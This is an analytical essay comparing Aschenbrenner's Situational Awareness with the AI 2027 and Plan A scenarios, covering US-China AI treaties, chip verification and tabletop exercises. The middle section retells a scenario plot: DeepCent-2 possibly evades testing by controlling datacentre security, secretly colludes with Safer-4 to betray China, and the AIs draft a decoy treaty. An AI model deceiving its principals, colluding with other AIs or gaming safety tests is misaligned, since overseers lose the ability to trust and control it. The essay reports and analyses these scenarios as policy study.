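*AI 2027* suggests that the same method could work if people knew how to align superintelligence. Two rivals could design an AI that always obeys their treaty and gradually put it in charge of both countries' computers. If one side broke the treaty when the AI controlled 30 per cent of its computers, it would have to fight those computers as well as all of its rival's. Treaty-bound AIs would also search for datacentres that their own country had hidden. The countries would not need to trust each other as long as they both trusted the AI.

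### How the slowdown ending settles the race

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China first discuss a deal in December 2027. Their AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute, and China expects to fall behind. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An appendix sets out how each country might check that the other is keeping an agreement.

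| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Intelligence agencies use agents, hacking and satellites to look for large training runs | They may miss a well-guarded secret server |
| Switching chips off | Inspectors check that both countries' AI chips are off | It is extremely costly, and over time it favours whichever side hides chips better |
| Devices attached to chips | Each country registers its advanced chips, and sealed devices report what the chips are doing | Both sides must help design the devices and allow regular inspections for tampering |
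| AI lie detectors | Officials answer questions about whether their country is cheating | Current lie detectors don't work well, and politicians don't want better ones |

In the story, engineers believe the devices could work, but the talks fail because neither government wants to look weak or fully trusts the technology. The United States then tightens its export controls and requires tracking devices on all chips.

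The countries meet again in June 2028, after America has built the superintelligent Safer-4. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. China suspects a trick but agrees to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it controls security at the datacentres where it is tested.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it cares nothing for China and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. The AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of those resources, because America is stronger, and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 would also help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources.

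The AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. The same mechanism enforces both treaties. The two countries will switch to chips that can run only Consensus-1, which in this ending must follow the treaty even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. Chip factories start making the new chips in August, and the two countries replace their old ones at the same rate so that neither gains by backing out halfway. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total.

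In AI 2027, DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so the American government knows that China has been deceived. Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, then elections. Countries later join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

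This more hopeful ending is therefore also a victory for one side, and it shows why China might distrust the late offer that Aschenbrenner proposes. The treaty prevents a war, and humanity survives. But the Chinese government signs on the advice of an AI that has already betrayed it, and loses power about two years later. Inspections couldn't protect China, because the AI it relied on to understand the treaty was working for the other side.

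Another appendix to *AI 2027* calls this ending's assumptions about solving alignment optimistic.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, though it considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

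Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it benefits them. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the president that the race is out of control. He proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing, prefers an enforced tie to defeat.

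The deal depends on controlling chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can order those companies to sell only to licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check that they do. The governments also track down existing chips. Most are easier to find because they are in datacentres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records help to find the others. The chips then go to licensed datacentres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing.

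Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that it is possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training or running models.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how auditors could do this without learning all of a datacentre's secrets. Taps on the network record the data moving between machines, and the operator commits to a record that it can't change later. The auditors then choose random samples and check them on computers with no outside connection. If 1 per cent of the recorded work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, provided the record was complete and each check could recognise a violation.

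Under Plan A, AI development continues, but the two countries set a common limit on model capability and raise it together. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them around the world. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded datacentres, while other AIs and people watch them. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, they get final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy.

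Other countries join as observers with little say. They follow the rules and get datacentres, access to the AIs and a share of the new wealth. This is close to Aschenbrenner's version of Atoms for Peace, except that China helps run the system from the start.

### Does Plan A prevent breakout?

Aschenbrenner fears that a country could secretly gain a lead of a few months. Plan A's main answer is that a secret project would be too slow, needing years to gain such a lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that an intelligence explosion would still take the hidden project more than a decade.

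The plan also removes some other advantages of cheating. AI research is public, so a secret project can't easily have better algorithms than everyone else. Both countries' permitted AIs are already very capable and improve together, which makes the deal more like the nuclear treaties of the 1980s than complete disarmament.

A country might instead break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips. To discourage this, each country puts its newest computers where the other could reach them. A country that left the deal would probably lose the machines it needed to win. The threat resembles the strikes that the Pentagon plans in *AI 2027*, but both sides know about it in advance and it is meant to preserve an agreement.

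The estimate for hidden chips may be too low because of smuggling. By ChinaTalk's count, the chips in China have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, of which smuggled chips account for 452,000. Buyers of smuggled chips are the least likely to appear accurately in sales records. If inspectors missed one smuggled chip in ten, the hidden share would be 2.5 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. If the time a secret project needs is inversely proportional to its compute, the project would then take six years instead of ten.

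The plan as a whole also may not hold for long. Algorithms and chips keep improving, and a computer of the size universities own might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. No inspection system could find every such computer. Alexander adds that arms control agreements often collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

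The monitoring technology may come too late. If it needs one to two years from July 2026, it will be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In November the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. On that schedule, governments would have to agree to slow down before they could properly check each other's compliance, perhaps by relying on satellites and switching off some chips.

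### Political objections to the deal

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would get access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. But China would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment.

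The events of *AI 2027* support this objection. China wants a deal most when it is losing, which is when America is least interested. Even when their AIs are equal in December 2027, neither government wants to be seen giving in. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming an unusually wise president. A real president would have to believe that winning the race was itself dangerous, because the United States might lose control of its own AI.

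Governments would also face hard decisions even with good monitoring. Auditors might find records that don't match, or a datacentre's operators might refuse them entry for a week. The president would have to decide whether this was cheating, an accident or an ordinary dispute, and whether it was worth ending the deal. Too strong a response might destroy the agreement when nobody had cheated, while too weak a response would make cheating safer.

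A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a government that believed in dangerous superintelligence would leave it to private companies, and notes that Plan A doesn't explore a government takeover. The plan does need a lot of state control, but inspections don't require state ownership. For example, international inspectors already visit private chemical plants to check that they aren't making chemical weapons.

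### Can expecting a race cause one?

Another objection is that Aschenbrenner's essays and, to a lesser extent, *AI 2027* could help to cause the race they predict. If American officials believe that China is racing towards superintelligence, they will cut off its chips, merge their laboratories and plan for war. Chinese officials will notice and may start the race that the Americans feared. Aschenbrenner's advice carries this risk because he wants the United States to "operate under the assumption" that China will make an all-out effort.

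The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison, was a race against an opponent that wasn't really competing. Fear of a German bomb drove the Americans and British to build one. By 1942, Germany had given up on producing a bomb during the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944, but the project continued. China's behaviour up to December 2026 also looks more like an attempt to stay close behind America than a crash programme for superintelligence.

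Aschenbrenner would reply that China doesn't need American rhetoric to notice AI, and that if the United States waited for proof of a Chinese project, it might find out too late. That risk is a good reason to prepare, but some preparations are more provocative than others. Better security at the laboratories makes theft harder without threatening anyone. Plans to bomb datacentres, or a declared aim of total military dominance, give China a reason to race even if it would rather not.

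*AI 2027*, by contrast, presents the race as a disaster, but a forecast can still influence the people it describes. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. A reader in government might conclude from it that racing ends in catastrophe, or that China will steal American models in 2027 and Washington should strike first. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly to give such readers something better to aim for.

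### Diplomacy up to December 2026

American and Chinese leaders are talking, though about much less than Plan A requires. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" after the summit and calls the approach modest and pragmatic but vital. Parallel work would require far less of the two governments than a treaty that placed inspectors in each other's datacentres.

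Washington already has an AI dialogue with China, and the American think tank IFP recommends using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, and that the two have worked on shared definitions of AI terms. Those definitions are useful preparation for a treaty, since inspectors can't enforce a limit that the two sides understand differently.

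Meanwhile, Washington acted in November against smuggled and rented chips, and China has threatened countermeasures against attempts to constrain its AI. AI 2027 describes a similar situation in August 2027, when American diplomats study a treaty while the White House tightens chip restrictions.

America's allies have had reason to doubt that they would be partners in an American project. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, its order applied to foreigners in general, including people in allied countries. Aschenbrenner's coalition would instead have needed to give trusted allies early access.

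Some allies are making agreements without Washington. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies' signatures may matter most, because shared warnings could give governments some idea of what the laboratories have found, whereas OpenBrain's allies in *AI 2027* have no way of learning about its internal models.

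Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His one-year deadline falls in November 2027, a month after European leaders in the AI 2027 scenario start holding summits to demand a pause.

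## Why the later scenario changed the earlier assumptions

*AI 2027* can only have changed Aschenbrenner's assumptions if it started from them, and the evidence that it did is limited. The April 2025 PDF does cite his work, linking to his chapter *Lock Down the Labs* in the passage about Chinese spies inside OpenBrain. Its introduction also calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, the same words Aschenbrenner used about AGI by 2027. The shared wording could be an echo or a coincidence.

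Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, credits two earlier writers of AI scenarios, L Rudolf L and Josh C, and doesn't mention Aschenbrenner. The omission is weak evidence against his influence, because Alexander was listing stories and Aschenbrenner wrote an argument. The team began work in the summer of 2024, just after the essays came out, so it could have drawn on them from the start. But a link in a passage about spying doesn't show that the rest of the story came from Aschenbrenner.

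### Shared sources

Several ideas in both works are older than either. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions came in late 2022. He had meant to continue the story but deleted the last chapter because, as he explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, AI in his story was starting to automate AI research by 2027 and the picture became too confusing. So three years before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, he had already placed the start of an intelligence explosion in 2027.

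Kokotajlo described an old plan among AI safety researchers, which he used to support. A responsible developer would keep its research secret, reach AGI first, then stop and use its lead to make the AI safe. Aschenbrenner's case for a two-year American lead applies this plan to a country. By having the scenario's leaders refuse to stop, Kokotajlo disagrees with his own former view at least as much as with Aschenbrenner's.

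Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI. A note in the PDF of *AI 2027* defines OpenBrain's alignment team as the people working on the problems that Aschenbrenner's old team, Superalignment, was trying to solve. For security levels, the PDF directly cites RAND's playbook on securing model weights.

Kokotajlo's views on theft come partly from conversations with security staff at AI companies. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said these staff assumed China had probably already penetrated their companies and saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. Aschenbrenner relied on similar conversations, so the two works' agreement that security is poor is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were unrelated.

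A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine suggests that the scenario can be read as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI laboratories' intellectual milieu. *Situational Awareness* shares that milieu, which explains much of what the two works have in common, though *AI 2027* may have inherited the warning about spies directly from the earlier work.

### Writing the story one period at a time

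AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025, and each new period followed whatever continuation seemed most plausible. When the draft reached an ending, it was thrown away and the process started again. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

A scenario writer has to make decisions that an essayist can avoid. Situational Awareness imagines officials with ambiguous evidence about a dangerous model and doesn't say what they should do. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee has to vote before the story can continue. Situational Awareness also leaves the legal form of The Project open, while AI 2027 tentatively specifies a type of defence contract. Some differences between the two works therefore come from AI 2027 filling gaps in Situational Awareness rather than disagreeing with it.

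The speed of robot production is another example. Aschenbrenner could write that robots might cause a delay of "a few years", but AI 2027 had to give a date. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team started from how quickly American factories switched to war production in the Second World War. He reasoned that Elon Musk might build industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. The team guessed an overall pace of about five times the wartime one. This figure is more specific than "a few years", but it depends on two guesses multiplied together. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says he is still sceptical.

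Working through the AI 2027 scenario changed some of its authors' minds. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that he came to expect AI to frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Aschenbrenner had mentioned both dangers as possible triggers for government action. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 support the order Alexander expected, since the government acted mainly because of hacking.

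AI 2027's method of asking what happens next doesn't explain why China runs short of chips in the scenario, while Aschenbrenner worried more about electricity. The team couldn't estimate Huawei's chip output that way, so they had to research chip supply separately.

It doesn't explain the slowdown ending either, because the team wrote that ending differently. According to Kokotajlo, they assumed an acceptable outcome and then looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly lead to it. OpenBrain's success in aligning its AI was therefore a condition the team set. Kokotajlo says the ending shows humanity "getting quite lucky."

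### What the tabletop exercises can show

The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play a crisis. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about ten people took roles such as the Chinese leadership, the US president, the chief executives of OpenBrain and a rival company, America's NATO allies and the general public. Someone also played the AIs and decided whether they were misaligned. In each turn, the players announced what they would do.

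Demand for some kind of deal was strong in probably most of the games. Players worried about misaligned AI, unemployment and an arms race. But the United States and China each feared that the other would agree and then run self-improving AI in a hidden datacentre. The games may explain why the scenario contains so much diplomacy, even though Aschenbrenner had dismissed an early treaty as fanciful. This is an inference, because Kokotajlo doesn't connect particular games with particular scenes. The games also partly support Aschenbrenner, who expected fear of cheating to be the obstacle.

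Exercises like these are good at revealing problems their designers have overlooked. Kokotajlo concluded from them that governments need better technology for checking what AI chips are doing. Any two governments that distrusted each other would have the same problem, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the players resembling real leaders.

The games are much worse at showing how likely something is. Suppose players wanted a deal in 15 of the 25 games. Even if each game were an independent random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. But the games weren't independent. The same team designed them, so an error in its assumptions could affect every result.

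The players are one source of error, because people who spend hours playing out an intelligence explosion probably already take the idea seriously, while a real president might not. Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection on his podcast. A Washington journalist had told him that none of the political leaders he talked to were aware that even stronger AI was possible, let alone AGI. Patel asked why a president who saw an impressive AI worker would expect superintelligence next, rather than a slightly better worker in a year or two. Kokotajlo said the team was uncertain about this.

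The player in the Chinese role also has to guess how Beijing thinks. If most players are Americans who work on AI, the game shows what such people expect China to do, which is useful for understanding American policy but is poor evidence about Chinese policy.

Having one player speak for a government also removes most of what slows governments down. A player can order a merger of AI companies in a sentence, while a president needs lawyers to find the legal authority, officials to carry out the order and companies to obey it. The exercises are therefore weak evidence that a president could reorganise the American industry as quickly as the one in the slowdown ending does.

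A game's designers influence the result through the roles and rules they choose. If the rules make AI more capable every turn, no player can discover that progress has stalled. Kokotajlo's list of roles doesn't include Congress or the courts, which also have little influence in the scenario. The authors may have left them out because they already expected the White House to dominate, in which case the games couldn't test that expectation.

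Military exercises have the same weakness. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired general who played the enemy commander sank much of the US fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. Officials can also ignore a game whose result turns out to be right. In September 1964, senior Americans took part in Sigma II, a war game in which North Vietnam did not give in to bombing. The US government began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam the following March.

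*AI 2027* compares its value to that of the US military's war games about Taiwan. The comparison is fair as a defence of preparing for possible crises, but military planners have more evidence to work with because they can count each side's ships and missiles, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. *AI 2027* acknowledges the difficulty, calling its task "impossible" and comparing it to predicting a third world war.

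### Winning the race or keeping control

The two papers also differ in what they treat as the main danger. In Situational Awareness, it is that the United States and its allies will fail to reach superintelligence first, while in AI 2027 it is that people will lose control of it.

Mowshowitz's *The Leopold Model*, which Aschenbrenner reviewed in draft, summarizes and critiques the essays and explains what this difference depends on. The two men agree that everyone loses if a country builds superintelligence without solving alignment, but Aschenbrenner thinks a few extra years would give researchers a very good chance of solving it. Mowshowitz points out that racing for a lead makes sense only if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, the race adds other dangers for no benefit, and if it is very hard, the lead will be too short to solve it.

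Kokotajlo is much less hopeful. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at about 70 per cent. Alexander said about 20 per cent, but his figure left out futures in which humanity survives under an oligarchy. These estimates are personal judgements, and the team doesn't share a single view. But they help explain why the first draft ended with humans losing control, since the team wrote it by repeatedly choosing what seemed most plausible.

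The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It praises the scenario but considers every path through superintelligence doomed as things stand. For someone who believes that, the only reason to care which country is ahead is to persuade that country to stop.

Kokotajlo told Patel that it would be "quite bad" if China got superintelligence before the United States, and that America couldn't simply slow down and let China take the lead. He disagrees with Aschenbrenner's plan mainly because he doubts that anyone would use a lead well. Even if the leading American project were three or six months ahead, he expects it would carry on as before. Many people at the companies think that alignment problems are minor, and others expect to solve them along the way.

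This is also why he changed his mind about secrecy. He used to think that AI companies should protect their research so that a responsible one could stay ahead. He now worries that secrecy would leave the alignment problem to about ten experts inside the leading company, and he would prefer 100 to 500 experts at companies and nonprofits who share their results. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner follows fairly directly from what each man fears, since secrecy helps protect a lead over China and openness lets more people check whether an AI is safe.

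Purpose doesn't explain why the government in AI 2027 stops short of nationalising OpenBrain. Kokotajlo said he had opposed nationalisation three years earlier, came to favour it as he lost faith in the companies, and still leaned towards it with some doubts. His preferences on nationalisation are closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to his own scenario.

In AI 2027, the president and OpenBrain sign a contract that says who decides what, because both have too much to lose from a public fight. The president can threaten to use the Defense Production Act, and the company's chief executive can threaten to fight him in court and turn the public against him. OpenBrain also has a good reason to tell the president about superintelligence early, because he might seize the company if he learned about it from a whistleblower.

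This account of how a bargain could happen is plausible, and it supplies the motives the scenario mostly leaves out. But it assumes both sides would rather share power than risk losing a fight. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic ended up in court, though Anthropic was easier to replace than OpenBrain would be.

### What changed between June 2024 and April 2025

The two works were published ten months apart, and some of their differences could simply reflect what happened in between. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner had to argue that China could catch up at all. By April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, AI 2027 could take strong Chinese laboratories as given, and it named DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as examples. R1 may have made a Chinese rival six months behind seem more realistic.

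The United States also got a new president in January 2025, halfway through the writing. Alexander told Patel that if AGI were due in 2040, he would rely on his general views about government and private industry. Because he expected it soon, he thought the choice between them depended on who was in charge, and he said company leaders had made "slightly better noises" about alignment than government leaders. That gave him a reason to be less keen on government control than he might have been in June 2024, but it doesn't explain why the scenario's president behaves as he does.

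Private investment also grew quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American datacentres over four years. After that, it was easier to imagine companies building superintelligence without money from Congress, as they do in AI 2027.

But the two works may not disagree much about money. According to *The Leopold Model*, Aschenbrenner thought private investors would pay for a $100 billion cluster but might need help with a trillion-dollar one. In *AI 2027*, the computing equipment OpenBrain uses in 2026 has cost $200 billion, much closer to the smaller figure. The intelligence explosion then begins before any company needs a trillion-dollar cluster. Congress may have nothing to pay for mainly because superintelligence arrives so early.

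Alexander also cites speed as his reason for giving legislators so little to do. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI develops as fast as it does in the scenario, there won't be time to pass safety laws or organise a popular campaign. The outcome will then depend on the leading company's executives, its alignment team, and ordinary employees who might rebel if the company acts recklessly. Aschenbrenner also expected very rapid progress, but he wanted the government to set up The Project beforehand, which would give Congress time to approve it.

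Kokotajlo was already worried about control of AI before Situational Awareness came out, so the events of the ten months between the two works don't explain why it matters so much more in AI 2027. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up the chance of millions of dollars in shares so that he could speak freely about safety.

### What a story needs

Alexander told Patel that the team wanted to provide the "transitional fossils" between today's chatbots and superintelligence, so that the ending would "feel earned". This aim belongs to storytelling as well as forecasting, and it favours a small cast and events that clearly lead to one another.

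*AI 2027* has one leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, and says it invented the company to avoid singling out a real one. It places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind and expects the gaps to widen as companies use their best models to build better ones. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are different from one another and roughly level. It doubts that the gaps will widen, partly because researchers who move between companies take ideas with them. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the objection still has force.

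AI 2027 makes the politics much simpler by having a single American company in the lead. Ten people on one committee can decide whether America slows down, and China is the only rival they have to consider. If three American companies were equally advanced, the government would have to restrain all three at once, as Aschenbrenner's merged project would. The committee's vote is central to the scenario partly because the story follows one company.

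A story also has to turn probabilities into events. The US government either discovers the theft of Agent-2 quickly or it doesn't, even if both outcomes are about equally likely, and a different choice there could have changed everything after it. Patel compared the authors' conclusions to a hash function, in which a tiny change to the input produces a completely different output. He warned against drastic policies, such as nationalisation, that would make sense in one version of the future and do harm in others. Both authors agreed with him.

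Genre probably influenced Aschenbrenner too. A persuasive essay needs a remedy that readers can support, and The Project would look weak if he spent as long on how it might fail as on why America needs it. Writing a plan as a story makes its difficulties harder to skip. Lawfare reports that the AI Futures Project now does this deliberately with its own proposals, including Plan A, and calls the method "scenario scrutiny". However, authors who test their own plan this way still choose what goes wrong in the story.

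Storytelling doesn't explain why AI 2027 keeps OpenBrain in private hands. A secret government laboratory in the desert would have been at least as dramatic, and the scenario gives China something very similar at Tianwan.
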